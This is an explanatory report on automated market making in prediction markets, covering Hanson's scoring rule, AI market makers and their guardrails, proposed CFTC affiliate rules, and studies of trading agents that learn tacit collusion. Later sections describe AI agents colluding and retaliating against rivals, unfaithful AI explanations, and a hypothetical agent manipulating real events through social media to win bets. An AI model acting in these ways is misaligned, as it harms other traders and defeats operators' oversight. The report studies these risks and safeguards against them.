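The standard automated market maker is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 2000s. The market maker sells shares in every outcome, each paying $1 if that outcome happens, and counts how many it has sold. If qᵢ is the number sold in outcome i, the rule computes

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

A buyer pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The operator chooses b, which determines how far a purchase of a given size moves the price. The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

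pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

Prices always add up to $1. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents trade against this rule. According to the paper, a trader who wants only to maximize expected profit on the current trade stops when the price matches her own estimate, as she would on an order book.

The operator is likely to lose money on this service. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), the loss is at most b × ln n for a market with n outcomes that opens with no shares sold, which makes all the opening prices equal.

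In a YES/NO market that opens at $0.50 with b = 100, traders must buy 100 × ln(0.80/0.20) = 138.63 YES shares to raise the price of YES to $0.80. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives the cost of such a move as b × ln((1 − old price)/(1 − new price)), which here is 100 × ln(0.50/0.20) = $91.63. If the event happens, the operator pays out $138.63 and loses $47.00. If it doesn't, the operator keeps the $91.63.

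| | b = 100 | b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's largest possible loss | $69.31 | $693.15 |
| Shares needed to move YES from $0.50 to $0.80 | 138.6 | 1,386.3 |
| Cost of those shares | $91.63 | $916.29 |
| Buyer's expected loss if the true chance is 50% | $22.31 | $223.14 |

The last row shows the cost of distorting the market. Someone who pushes YES to $0.80 when the true chance is 50% pays $91.63 for shares worth $69.31 on average. A better-informed trader can then buy NO until the price returns to $0.50, and she expects to gain the $22.31 that the manipulator expects to lose. Whoever sets b therefore sets both the operator's subsidy and the cost of a misleading price. Even the larger figure would be a small expense for a political campaign that wanted a good headline, though the misleading price would last only until someone corrected it.

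### What the formula leaves open

The operator's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices of the winning outcome. *LOPMM* (2026) derives it as b × ln(closing price / opening price). The order of the trades doesn't affect the loss, so nobody can extract money just by buying and selling in a particular sequence.

By the same expression, the operator's maximum loss depends on the opening price as well as b. Suppose an AI opens a market with YES at $0.95 and NO at $0.05, and NO wins. With b = 100, the operator could lose up to 100 × ln(1/0.05) = $299.57, more than four times the $69.31 in the table. An operator who sets b but lets an AI choose the opening prices has therefore not set a fixed limit on the subsidy.

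Other formulas spread the liquidity differently. In a constant-product market maker, a pool holds x YES shares and y NO shares and adjusts the price so that x × y stays the same. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the pool's holdings at each price, from which the cost of moving the price can be calculated. With the same $69.31 at risk, the price is cheaper to move in the middle than under Hanson's rule and more expensive to move at the extremes. Moving YES from $0.50 to $0.80 costs about $69 in a constant-product market and $92 under Hanson's rule, while moving it from $0.95 to $0.99 costs about $388 and $161 respectively.

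*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves a general version of this. Under some technical conditions, if two market makers have the same maximum loss, neither can be more liquid than the other at every price. An AI might make a better choice of which prices get more liquidity, but it can't find a formula that supplies more at every price without raising the maximum loss.

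### Quoting on an order book

Market makers on Kalshi and Polymarket have to set their own buying and selling prices. The gap between the two is the spread, which is 2 cents if they buy YES at $0.60 and sell it at $0.62.

A market maker's buy and sell offers rarely fill in equal numbers. If it buys 1,000 YES contracts and sells only 200, it is left with an inventory of 800 and would lose most of what it spent if the outcome is NO. It usually responds by lowering both quotes, say to $0.58 and $0.60, so that more people buy from it and fewer sell to it. An AI has to judge whether the imbalance is chance or a sign that its estimate is wrong.

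Better-informed traders are a bigger danger. Suppose the fair price is $0.62, but one buyer in ten already knows that the event will happen and one seller in ten knows that it won't. If the market maker sells at price a, it gains a − 0.62 on average from ordinary buyers and loses 1 − a to the informed one. It breaks even when

0.9 × (a − 0.62) = 0.1 × (1 − a),

which gives a = $0.658. The same reasoning gives a buying price of $0.558. The market maker needs a spread of 10 cents just to avoid losing money. In this simple model the break-even spread always equals the share of informed traders in dollars, so if half of them are informed, it is 50 cents, with quotes at $0.31 and $0.81.

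Few ordinary traders would accept such prices, so most of those left would be informed traders. This is why market makers withdraw when news breaks. They can withdraw before a scheduled announcement, such as an interest-rate decision. An unscheduled event comes without warning, and whoever reads the news first can trade against their old quotes.

### The cost of slow quotes

If a market maker is still offering to sell 1,000 YES contracts at $0.62 when the event becomes certain, the first trader to buy them all makes $380 before fees, and the market maker loses the same amount. Smaller errors also attract traders. If one person offers YES at $0.55 and another offers NO at $0.42, a trader can buy both for $0.97 and collect $1 whatever happens. This is arbitrage, a profit from inconsistent prices that requires no opinion about the event.

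*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders extracted $40 million from Polymarket in this way over the period it studied. It found inconsistent prices within single markets and across related ones. For example, a team can't win a championship without reaching the final. If YES on reaching the final costs $0.27 and NO on winning the title costs $0.70, the pair costs $0.97 and pays at least $1.

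The $40 million total covers both kinds of arbitrage, so it doesn't measure losses on slow quotes alone. Some of the mistakes may have come from ordinary traders, or lasted long enough for a person to notice. The total also includes only the opportunities that somebody took, because it is based on completed trades. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) uses frequent snapshots of the order book, which can also capture inconsistent prices that nobody traded on. Still, the $40 million estimate shows that a market maker should expect other software to search its quotes for errors.

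Fees provide some protection. Kalshi's fee on orders that take a standing offer, as simulated in PredictionMarketBench, would add about 1.7 cents to each of the two purchases at $0.55 and $0.42. The trader would pay 3.4 cents in fees to earn 3 cents, and so would not make the trade. But a fee this small offers little protection when real news arrives. Someone who takes a stale $0.62 offer on an event that has become certain still keeps more than 36 cents per contract. The fee also lets small pricing errors last longer, since nobody profits from correcting them.

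Slow decision-making limits what a language model can do as a market maker. The agents in Prediction Arena made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, which is far too slow to manage quotes during a football match. It would be more practical for ordinary software to post and cancel orders while the model updates the fair-price estimate and the width of the spread. The software should also be able to withdraw every quote without input from the model.

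Hanson's rule can use a single formula to price every combination of several events, which prevents the inconsistencies that separate quotes allow. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of events. Ten football games without draws have 1,024 possible sets of results, and in a market over all of them with b = 100, the market maker can lose up to $693, ten times as much as with one game.

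### How well an AI might do it

An AI market maker could control the depth of a formula-based market (b), the spread and size of quotes on an order book, the maximum inventory it holds, and the division of a subsidy among markets. The argument for delegating these settings is that they depend on changing conditions. A quiet market on a city's temperature needs a different spread from a market on a live football match, and no operator can set thousands of spreads by hand.

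*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) tested Hanson's rule against an adaptive program that updated its beliefs from the trades it saw. Participants watched a point move at random on a screen and traded on outcomes related to its path. The same people traded with both market makers, so differences between groups of traders couldn't explain the results. At similar liquidity, the adaptive program had more stable prices and lower expected losses.

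The adaptive market maker had no maximum loss. Brahma and colleagues also found a trade-off between adapting quickly to a shock and settling on a steady price when nothing is happening. A market maker that responds strongly to each trade will catch up with real news sooner, but a manipulator can also move its price more easily. The test is good evidence that adaptive pricing can work, although it was artificial and the program wasn't a language model.

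Recent trials of language models are less encouraging. All four models in ForecastGym were less accurate than the markets' opening prices. Suppose a model estimates an event's probability at 70% when other traders estimate 62%, and it offers to buy YES contracts at $0.69 and sell them at $0.71. The other traders will keep selling to it at $0.69 until it lowers its bid or runs out of money. If their estimate is right, the model's expected loss is 7 cents per contract, or $70 on 1,000 contracts.

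A sensible model would give the existing price a lot of weight, so it would add little to a market where many people already trade. It could help more in a market that has no price yet, but nobody is there to correct its mistakes.

#### Dividing a subsidy

Suppose an operator has $10,000 to spend on YES/NO markets that open at $0.50 under Hanson's rule. It could support 100 markets with b = 144, risking $100 on each, or ten markets with b = 1,443, risking $1,000 on each. Traders earn more for good information in the larger markets. If a trader correctly moves the price from 50% to 80%, her expected profit is about $28 in a smaller market and $278 in a larger one. A person might not do an hour's research for $28, but an AI trader that costs little to run might, as Buterin suggested in describing AI players in very small markets.

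An AI that divides the subsidy would do better to aim for improvement in a market's accuracy between its opening and some fixed time before the deadline than for trading volume. Pursuing volume would send the money to popular sports, which need it least, and traders could attract subsidies by trading with themselves (wash trading). The operator can measure the improvement in accuracy only after the outcome is known, and one market provides very little evidence, so the AI should shift money between types of market slowly.

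### Guardrails for an adaptive market maker

#### A fixed loss budget

On an order book, no formula gives the market maker's worst-case loss, so the operator has to calculate it. The strict rule for trading agents, which adds up the cost of every open position, is too harsh for a market maker that buys both sides. Suppose it has bought 500 YES contracts at $0.60 and 300 NO contracts at $0.38, for a total of $414. If the event happens, it receives $500 and gains $86. If the event doesn't happen, it receives $300 and loses $114, which is the amount the budget should count.

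The market maker's budget should also count offers that nobody has accepted yet. When news breaks, traders may take all the offers on one side within a second, and a budget that counts only completed trades would not show the problem until afterwards.

#### Bounds and speed limits on b

Changing b while a market is open can let traders exploit the market maker. Suppose traders have raised YES to $0.80 with b = 100, and an AI changes b to 1,000 without adjusting the share count. The formula now gives a price of about $0.53, although nobody has sold anything. The AI can keep the price at $0.80 by adjusting the share count, but traders can exploit that too.

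Suppose traders have noticed that the AI raises b whenever a market becomes busy. The true chance is 50%. A manipulator buys YES until the price reaches $0.80, with an expected loss of $22.31. The AI responds by raising b to 1,000. The manipulator then buys NO until the YES price falls back to $0.50, with an expected gain of $223.14. His expected profit is about $201, at the operator's expense, although the price ends where it began. Hanson's rule prevents a profit from this kind of round trip only while b stays the same.

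Limiting how fast the AI can raise b removes nearly all of the profit. If the limit is 10% a day, the manipulator gains $24.55 when he moves the price back and keeps $2.23 overall, and another trader may buy the cheap NO shares before he does. The operator should also count each increase against the loss budget. Raising b from 100 to 1,000 at a price of $0.80 can add as much as 900 × ln(1/0.20) = $1,448 to the possible loss, far more than the same increase would have added when the market opened. The simplest protection is to let the AI choose b before trading opens and then lock it.

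These limits work only if the AI can't widen them itself, so the authority to change them has to lie elsewhere.

#### Duties to keep quoting

A market maker that leaves whenever trading becomes risky isn't much use, so an operator can require it to quote both buy and sell prices for a minimum number of hours, with a maximum spread. But under this rule the market maker can lose money to traders who know more than it does. Suppose the maximum spread is 10 cents, the fair price is $0.62, and half of all buyers know that the event will happen. If the market maker sells at $0.67, it gains an average of 5 cents per contract from the uninformed buyers and loses 33 cents per contract to the informed ones, for an average loss of 14 cents.

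Someone has to cover that loss, or the rules need exceptions. An exemption for scheduled announcements is easy to check because everyone knows the time in advance. A general right to withdraw in "unusual conditions" would let an AI avoid the duty whenever it predicted a loss. Wider spreads during sudden news may be a better compromise than withdrawal, provided the operator publishes their size and duration in advance.

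#### Published parameters

The operator can publish the AI's loss budget, maximum spread, minimum size and required hours, and a record of each parameter change. Publishing the full quoting strategy would be risky because traders could anticipate the AI's moves, as in the example with b. Published spreads might also help several market makers keep their prices high without an explicit agreement.

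### Operators' trading arms

Market making is most sensitive when the operator's own company does it. Most prediction markets have an in-house market maker, according to O'Boyle's *CFTC Rule Proposal* (2026). Kalshi's sister company Kalshi Trading quotes on Kalshi, and the trading firm Susquehanna quotes on Rothera, an exchange in which it owns 45%. Newer companies often combine several businesses. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity CFTC proposes market participant affiliation rules* describes them as seeking a "full stack" of licences that covers trading, clearing and customer accounts.

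The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), a set of rules proposed on 30 July, explains why it is a problem for an exchange's affiliate to trade on that exchange. An exchange decides how quickly traders get data, whose order comes first and who receives a discount. It can see information that other traders can't. It also has to investigate misconduct, and the suspect may be an affiliate it profits from. CME, a large rival exchange operator, called the risks of trading on an affiliated exchange the "most acute". The CFTC counted at least six exchanges that allow an affiliate to trade for its own account.

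The proposal would ban such trading unless the affiliate acts as a genuine market maker. The exchange would have to fill everyone else's orders before the affiliate's at the same price, even if the affiliate's came first. Suppose the affiliate offers 500 contracts at $0.62 and an independent trader later offers 100 at the same price. A buyer of 300 would get 100 from the independent trader and 200 from the affiliate. The affiliate could still sell first by lowering its price to $0.61, which would also save the buyer money.

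The affiliate would also have to quote both sides continuously in the products it covers. The exchange's programme would set minimum hours and limits on the spread, and the affiliate could take a position on the outcome only as a result of its quoting. Willkie's *Potential New Conflicts of Interest Rules for Affiliates of CFTC-Regulated Entities* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further requirements. An independent firm would monitor the exchange's conflict procedures and certify every year that the affiliate meets the conditions. Customers would have to acknowledge a notice about the affiliate before placing orders in each session. Any incentive the exchange offered the affiliate would have to be open to independent traders on terms at least as good.

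The CFTC chose this over a complete ban because prediction markets list many small, short-lived contracts that independent market makers ignore. The priority rule is meant to shrink the affiliate's role automatically as competitors arrive. Cboe, another exchange operator, questioned whether an affiliate needs to trade, since an exchange can pay independent firms to quote. The CFTC replied that payments may not attract those firms to an unproven exchange or to thousands of thin markets.

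The rules are weakest in those same thin markets. If only the affiliate is quoting, giving others priority protects nobody, as the CFTC acknowledges. That leaves mainly the spread limit and the ban on taking sides. The ban is hard to enforce because a market maker that holds 800 YES contracts may be betting on YES or may just have been unlucky. The CFTC considered limiting the net position at the end of a trading period but left this out because genuine market makers sometimes end up with unbalanced holdings.

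A position limit looks more attractive if an AI sets the quotes. An investigator can ask a human trader why she wanted to hold 800 contracts, but an AI's explanation may not describe what produced its orders. Anyone with the records can check the size of its position, however. The limit could vary by product and allow time to reduce a large position, which would address the CFTC's concern.

AI also makes it harder to separate an exchange from its trading affiliate. The proposed guidance calls for separate offices, separate staff apart from some administrative and technical employees, and systems that keep private information from the affiliate. But if an exchange trained a model on customers' unfilled orders and its affiliate then used that model, the affiliate might benefit from private data without seeing an order. Effective separation therefore has to cover AI training data, memory and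 logs as well as people and databases.

The public could comment on the proposal until 5 October 2026. The CFTC invited comment on alternatives including a complete ban and a cap on the affiliate's share of trading.

### Paying others to supply liquidity

An operator without a trading arm can reward independent market makers. US exchanges already have to file such programmes with the CFTC. On 12 August, CFTC staff issued a letter about deficient filings that explicitly covers market-maker and liquidity programmes (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*). Staff warned against rewards that could encourage wash trading (O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*). They also consider short, fixed and transparent terms more likely to satisfy competition rules (Finance Magnates,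 *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*).

Paying traders for volume can reward wash trading, in which a firm trades with itself. Suppose an operator pays 1 cent for every contract traded and charges a fee of half a cent. A firm with two accounts can sell 10,000 contracts to itself, pay $50 in fees and collect $100 without supplying any liquidity. A reward for keeping competitive offers open is harder to abuse, although a trader could still post offers when he expects nobody to accept them.

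On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed formal standards for incentive programmes in a 226-page rule that mostly covers other customer protections. Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules* reports concern that guaranteed profits, rebates that cover losses and rewards for meeting aggressive volume targets could encourage manipulation. The standards would apply to exchanges, clearinghouses and swap-trading platforms, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026).

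It is less clear how far the new standards cover payments for liquidity, and the press coverage concentrates on promotions for retail customers. A ban or limit on loss-covering rebates could matter a great deal to market makers, because an operator that requires them to keep quoting during breaking news may want to compensate them for their losses. Until the CFTC adopts a final rule, the August letter is the clearer guide to how its staff treat these programmes.

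The filing rules may also restrict what an AI can do with a subsidy. Under the December proposal, an operator would have to file each promotional campaign separately, even under an already filed programme. Qualifying campaigns could start one business day after filing, instead of the usual ten. If this applied to liquidity rewards, an AI couldn't introduce a new reward every hour. The operator could perhaps file a formula and let the AI supply its inputs, but the preference for fixed, transparent terms suggests that the formula would need narrow limits. Comments are open for 60 days after publication in the US Federal Register, and the proposal may change.

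### A formula or an adaptive AI

A formula's main advantage is that anyone can check it. A trader who suspects unfair treatment can recompute the price from the liquidity parameter b and the number of shares sold. To check an AI's price, she would need the model, its instructions and all its input data, and the same inputs might still produce a different quote. Even with a complete record, she might not be able to tell whether the AI widened the spread because of news or because her account usually wins.

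A fixed formula, however, wastes money. It keeps selling at old prices after news breaks, and its liquidity parameter, b, may be far too small for one market and too large for another. Brahma and colleagues' results suggest that an adaptive market maker can provide similar liquidity at a lower expected cost. For a large operator with thousands of markets, the savings could outweigh the benefit of a formula that is easy to check, particularly where several independent firms compete and traders can ignore a bad quote.

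A loss budget makes an adaptive AI safer, but the AI has to stop quoting when it reaches its limit. This is most likely to happen during a shock, when people most want to trade. Hanson's rule never has to stop, because its design limits how much it can lose.

An operator can combine a pricing formula with an AI market maker by reserving money for each. With $100 for a YES/NO market that opens at $0.50, it could put $69.31 behind a formula with b = 100 and give the AI the remaining $30.69 to offer better prices. If the AI used up its share or an employee switched it off, traders could still use the formula's prices, though trading would cost them more. The operator could lose no more than $100, provided its software counts the AI's open offers correctly.

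## Collusion, manipulation and agents that act alike

Loss limits protect whoever funds an agent or a market maker, but they do little for others who rely on the price. A hundred agents can each stay within a $300 exposure cap and still bet a total of $30,000 on the same mistake. Agents can also learn not to compete with one another, which no limit on a single account would prevent.

### Trading programs that learn not to compete

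Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ran simulations in which trading programs learned to earn cartel-like profits, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

In the simulated market, a new short-lived asset appears in every round. Two informed traders know what it will be worth at the end of the round and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. "Information-insensitive" investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price. The nearest equivalent on Kalshi would be a daily contract that two firms can predict much better than anyone else.

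An informed trader who places a larger order profits on more units, but also pushes the price closer to the asset's true value and so earns less on each. Let D be the gap between the true value and its long-run average, and let λ be the amount by which each unit ordered moves the price. If λ stays fixed, two traders do best as follows.

| | Competing | Acting as a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Order from each trader | D/(3λ) | D/(4λ) |
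| Average price move towards the true value | 2/3 of the gap | 1/2 of the gap |
| Average profit of each trader | D²/(9λ) | D²/(8λ) |

The cartel earns 12.5% more by trading less. If the long-run average is $0.50 and the true value is $0.80, the price reaches $0.70 on average under competition but only $0.65 under the cartel.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of scores for every order it could place in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. After each round, the program updates the score of the order it placed:

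new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation).

Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01, so a single round changes a score only slightly, and ρ at 0.95, so future profits count almost as much as present ones. The programs start by trying orders at random and gradually switch to the ones with the highest scores. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

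#### Punishing a rival

When there was little random trading and the information-insensitive investors had a strong presence, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish a rival that didn't. The researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a single round. It earned more in that round, but in the next one both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They reacted more weakly the round after, then returned to cautious trading. The programs made about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, which put their earnings about 10% above the competitive level.

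This depended on the programs having access to the last price, because an unusually large move suggested that the other program had traded aggressively. When the researchers hid that price, the extra profit disappeared.

#### Learning the wrong lesson from bad luck

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still earned more than they would have under competition, but without punishing each other. For example, if a program places a large buy order just as noise traders happen to buy heavily too, the price jumps and the program takes a big loss. It then gives large orders a low score and rarely tries them again, so the score stays low even though the loss was bad luck. A lucky win distorts the scores less, because the program keeps repeating the winning order until its score falls to a realistic level.

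Both programs therefore end up too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, it made more money and its rival did not respond. The program then went back to trading cautiously, even though this was less profitable. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

Under both mechanisms, more collusion meant lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. In the low-noise experiment, each program earned an average of about 54 units of profit per round, almost all of it from the information-insensitive investors. Collusion generally weakened as the researchers raised the number of programs from two to nine.

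Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and they acknowledge that competition law looks for communication or shared intent. But the price is equally inaccurate whatever the behaviour is called. For choosing a remedy, the cause matters more than the name. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory might prevent punishment but make the learning bias worse.

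The simulations differ greatly from a real prediction market. At one round a day, 20 million rounds would take about 55,000 years, so a firm would have to train its program in a simulator, as some hedge funds do, and its real competitors might behave differently from the simulated ones. In a real market, a new trader could also notice that a contract worth $0.80 was selling for $0.65 and buy it, but no new informed trader could enter the simulation. The risk is therefore greatest in specialised markets where only two or three firms have good data.

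### Language models are less predictable

Most trading agents built on language models haven't practised on millions of rounds of the same market, so they may not learn either habit. They can still keep prices uncompetitive. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five simulated firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The four largest together held 95% of the market. They produced less than they would have under competition, which kept the price up. The paper treats this as evidence of intentional collusion, but GPT-4 is an old model, and a high price alone doesn't show why the firms produced less.

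Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this more directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate from the apparent collusion, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. Real collusion needs enforcement, so the rival should retaliate strongly enough to make deviating unprofitable.

In a trading market similar to the one above, language models without special instructions earned no more than competitive profits. Tran and Yu ran 24 tests in which traders could see one another's orders, and found no significant retaliation in any. Models told to punish a rival did so, which shows that the method could detect retaliation. Q-learning programs in the same market traded almost as cautiously as a cartel but didn't punish each other, which fits the learning bias that Dou and colleagues describe.

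Some agents made cartel-like profits by accident. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, by having it trade against copies of itself. It learned to order the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value, which in one version of the market happened to earn 15% more than competition would. The model did the same when it traded alone, so it can't have been cooperating.

Training against other opponents had a different effect. In a separate game in which two firms set prices, the researchers trained the same model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and it learned to match the rival's cuts. When it then played a copy of itself, both charged twice their costs and earned 49% more than under competition. If one cut its price by 10%, the other matched the full cut. In four of nine training runs, this response made the cut unprofitable. When the researchers instead trained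 the model against a rival that copied its last price, it didn't react to a cut at all, but its prices and profits were almost the same, so nobody could have distinguished the two models by their prices.

Of the models that Tran and Yu tested without extra training, only GPT-5.2 retaliated against price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. They caution that their results don't show that deployed agents are safe. They used two simple markets, with no order books, and tested few frontier models. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about agents that a firm has trained for profit against particular rivals than about general-purpose models told to trade well.

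### A thousand agents, one opinion

Agents that never react to one another can still distort a price by making the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded under Hanson's rule, betting on which of two answers to a quiz question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means the copies always erred together.

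If N agents have an error correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

For ten agents and a correlation of 0.70, this is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding agents hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The ten-agent market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. Forty agents did no better than ten.

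The same arithmetic can be applied to a price. Suppose each agent's estimate of a probability is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors of 100 agents are independent, their average is typically off by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.70, the average is typically off by about 8.4 points. The number of traders would be the same in both cases and the volume could be too, so nobody could detect the larger error from those figures. A better-informed person could bet against the agents, but moving the price back might take thousands of dollars.

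Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The quiz questions target common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the problem. Real agents can also look things up, although those using the same search service will often find the same pages.

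Mixing models from different families helps, but the correlation between them was still 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

A mixture of models can also be unstable. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in a simulated asset market. Price bubbles sometimes formed in mixed groups even when only a minority of the models tended to create bubbles on their own. More advanced models adapted to the others' behaviour, which could raise their profits and make prices more volatile. Event contracts are less prone to bubbles because they pay at most $1 on a known date, but an agent may still buy at $0.70 because it expects others to pay $0.80 tomorrow.

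Errors can spread further if agents treat the market price as evidence. If a few large orders raise a price from $0.50 to $0.60, agents that trust the price will raise their own estimates and may buy more. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes AI tools that summarise prediction-market prices for analysts, and trading systems that use those prices to allocate money. Many such systems could react in the same way at once without coordinating, though the paper describes its strongest claims about this as speculative.

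### Manipulating prices and events

#### Moving a price

Manipulators can exploit that trust. Informed traders can profit by correcting a false price, and Hanson argued in 2009 that manipulators can even improve accuracy by giving informed traders more to win. But this correction requires somebody to be watching the market. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), who moved prices at random in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

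The experiment shows that prices can stay distorted, but not how often anyone distorts them for gain. A large trade isn't enough evidence of manipulation either. The French trader who bet on Trump in 2024 may have raised the price a great deal, but a buyer who believes in his bet isn't manipulating the market.

Begin and colleagues simulated hostile traders by telling some of their agents to bet against the truth. With eight hostile agents out of ten, the market's answer was right 58.8% of the time, compared with about 68% when all ten were honest. The accuracy of a debate among the same agents fell to 50.0%, the same as random guessing.

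#### Faking volume

Wash trading is especially easy with event contracts. A trader with two accounts can buy 1,000 YES contracts at $0.50 in one and 1,000 NO contracts at $0.50 in the other, and get the $1,000 back, minus fees, whatever the outcome.

With the Kalshi fees simulated in PredictionMarketBench, the two accounts would pay about $22 in total to create $1,000 of reported volume. With YES at $0.05 and NO at $0.95, they would pay only about $4, because the fee is lower at extreme prices while volume still counts the full $1 payout. High volume in longshots is therefore especially weak evidence of real interest. The CFTC staff warned about wash trading in August, but the warning doesn't show how common the practice is.

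#### Changing the outcome

A trader can also influence the event itself or the source used to settle the market. In a documented case from July 2026, artificial plays distorted Spotify's play counts, although their removal doesn't prove that a bettor bought them. The three congressional candidates whom Kalshi fined for betting on their own campaigns had some power over the results, but their bets don't prove that they tried to win or lose because of them. A related danger is that a trader could buy votes in a dispute over the outcome.

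Exposure caps offer limited protection against outcome manipulation because small bets can have large payoffs. An agent with a $300 cap can buy 3,000 YES contracts at $0.10 and gain $2,700 if the event happens. If it can also post on social media, send emails or pay for online services, it might find it easier to change the outcome than to predict it. This risk is hypothetical. A principal can reduce it by keeping the agent's trading account separate from tools that affect the outside world, and operators can reduce it by not listing events that one person can cheaply bring about.

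### Safeguards for the whole market

#### Position limits across accounts

An operator can limit how much any one trader holds in a market, but the limit has to apply to the combined total across that trader's accounts. If the French trader had divided his $30 million equally among his four accounts, each would have held $7.5 million. A limit of $10 million per account wouldn't have affected him, but the same limit per person would have cut his position by two-thirds.

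Operators therefore need to know who owns each account. If they can't establish this directly, they can look for accounts that share a funding source or trade in similar ways. AI agents make similar trading a less reliable sign of common ownership. Two strangers who use the same agent product may place the same orders within seconds of each other, and software could easily mistake them for one person.

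A limit per owner also doesn't address agents that share a model but belong to different people. Begin and colleagues suggest that operators track the effective number of independent forecasters and consider asking traders which model they use. Calculating that number requires many resolved questions, so it can't provide a warning during a single important market. An operator that knew 60% of the open YES contracts belonged to agents running one model could still publish that figure next to the price.

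Strict limits can also make errors harder to correct. If 100 agents have together bet $30,000 on a mistaken forecast, a $5,000 limit on each trader may prevent the one person who knows better from correcting the price.

#### Auctions at short intervals

In continuous trading, the first order to arrive gets the best price. An operator could instead collect orders for a second or so and then fill all the compatible ones at a single price. This reduces the advantage of being the fastest bot.

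The market maker lost $380 because it was still offering 1,000 YES contracts at $0.62 when the event became certain. In an auction, three bots might each bid for all 1,000 contracts, at $0.98, $0.97 and $0.95. Only the highest bidder would buy, because the price that matches supply with demand is between $0.97 and $0.98. The market maker would lose at most $30, so it could quote narrower spreads the rest of the time.

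This works only if the bots compete. If a single bot bids, or if all three have learned to bid $0.63, the market maker still loses about $370. Auctions wouldn't stop bots from learning to collude. In the market that Dou and colleagues simulated, the programs colluded even though traders submitted their orders together and received one price. Auctions also do nothing about an error that all the bots share. In a thin market, one person with two accounts may be the only bidder and could set almost any price.

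#### Surveillance with AI

Villani (2026) reports in Law360, a legal news service, that AI is playing a growing role in policing prediction markets. Attorneys told him that regulators and investigators are starting to use it effectively. Their impressions are useful, but they don't measure how often the tools make errors. Corso (2026) reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, spoke publicly on 20 October 2026 about his agency's use of AI.

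Because manipulators are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged accounts are honest. Suppose an operator has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are manipulating prices. Its software catches 90% of the manipulators and wrongly flags 1% of the honest traders. It will flag 900 manipulators and 9,990 honest traders, so only about one flagged account in twelve belongs to a manipulator. These flags might help investigators choose cases, but automatically freezing every flagged account would lock nearly 10,000 innocent traders out of their money. To make nine in ten flags correct, the operator would need to cut the error rate for honest traders to about 0.01%.

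Collusion is harder to detect than wash trading because its signs are ambiguous. Tran and Yu's agents, for example, reached the same prices with and without enforcement. The agents' written reasoning is also unreliable evidence. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, the open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, so software that searched agents' notes for threats would have flagged the wrong agents.

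Forcing a deviation in a copy of the market gives better evidence, but an operator can't copy an agent that runs on someone else's computer. The operator could ask large trading firms to run their agents in a test market before trading, much as an exchange might test a new connection. But firms could submit a better-behaved version than the one they trade with, and an agent that keeps learning may change after passing. The test would suit a market dominated by a few firms better than one with thousands of small accounts.

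### Do more bots make prices more accurate?

More bots can improve prices. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites research showing that algorithmic trading in financial markets improved liquidity and helped prices absorb information. Arbitrage bots also remove contradictions between the prices of related contracts. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, adding programs generally weakened collusion.

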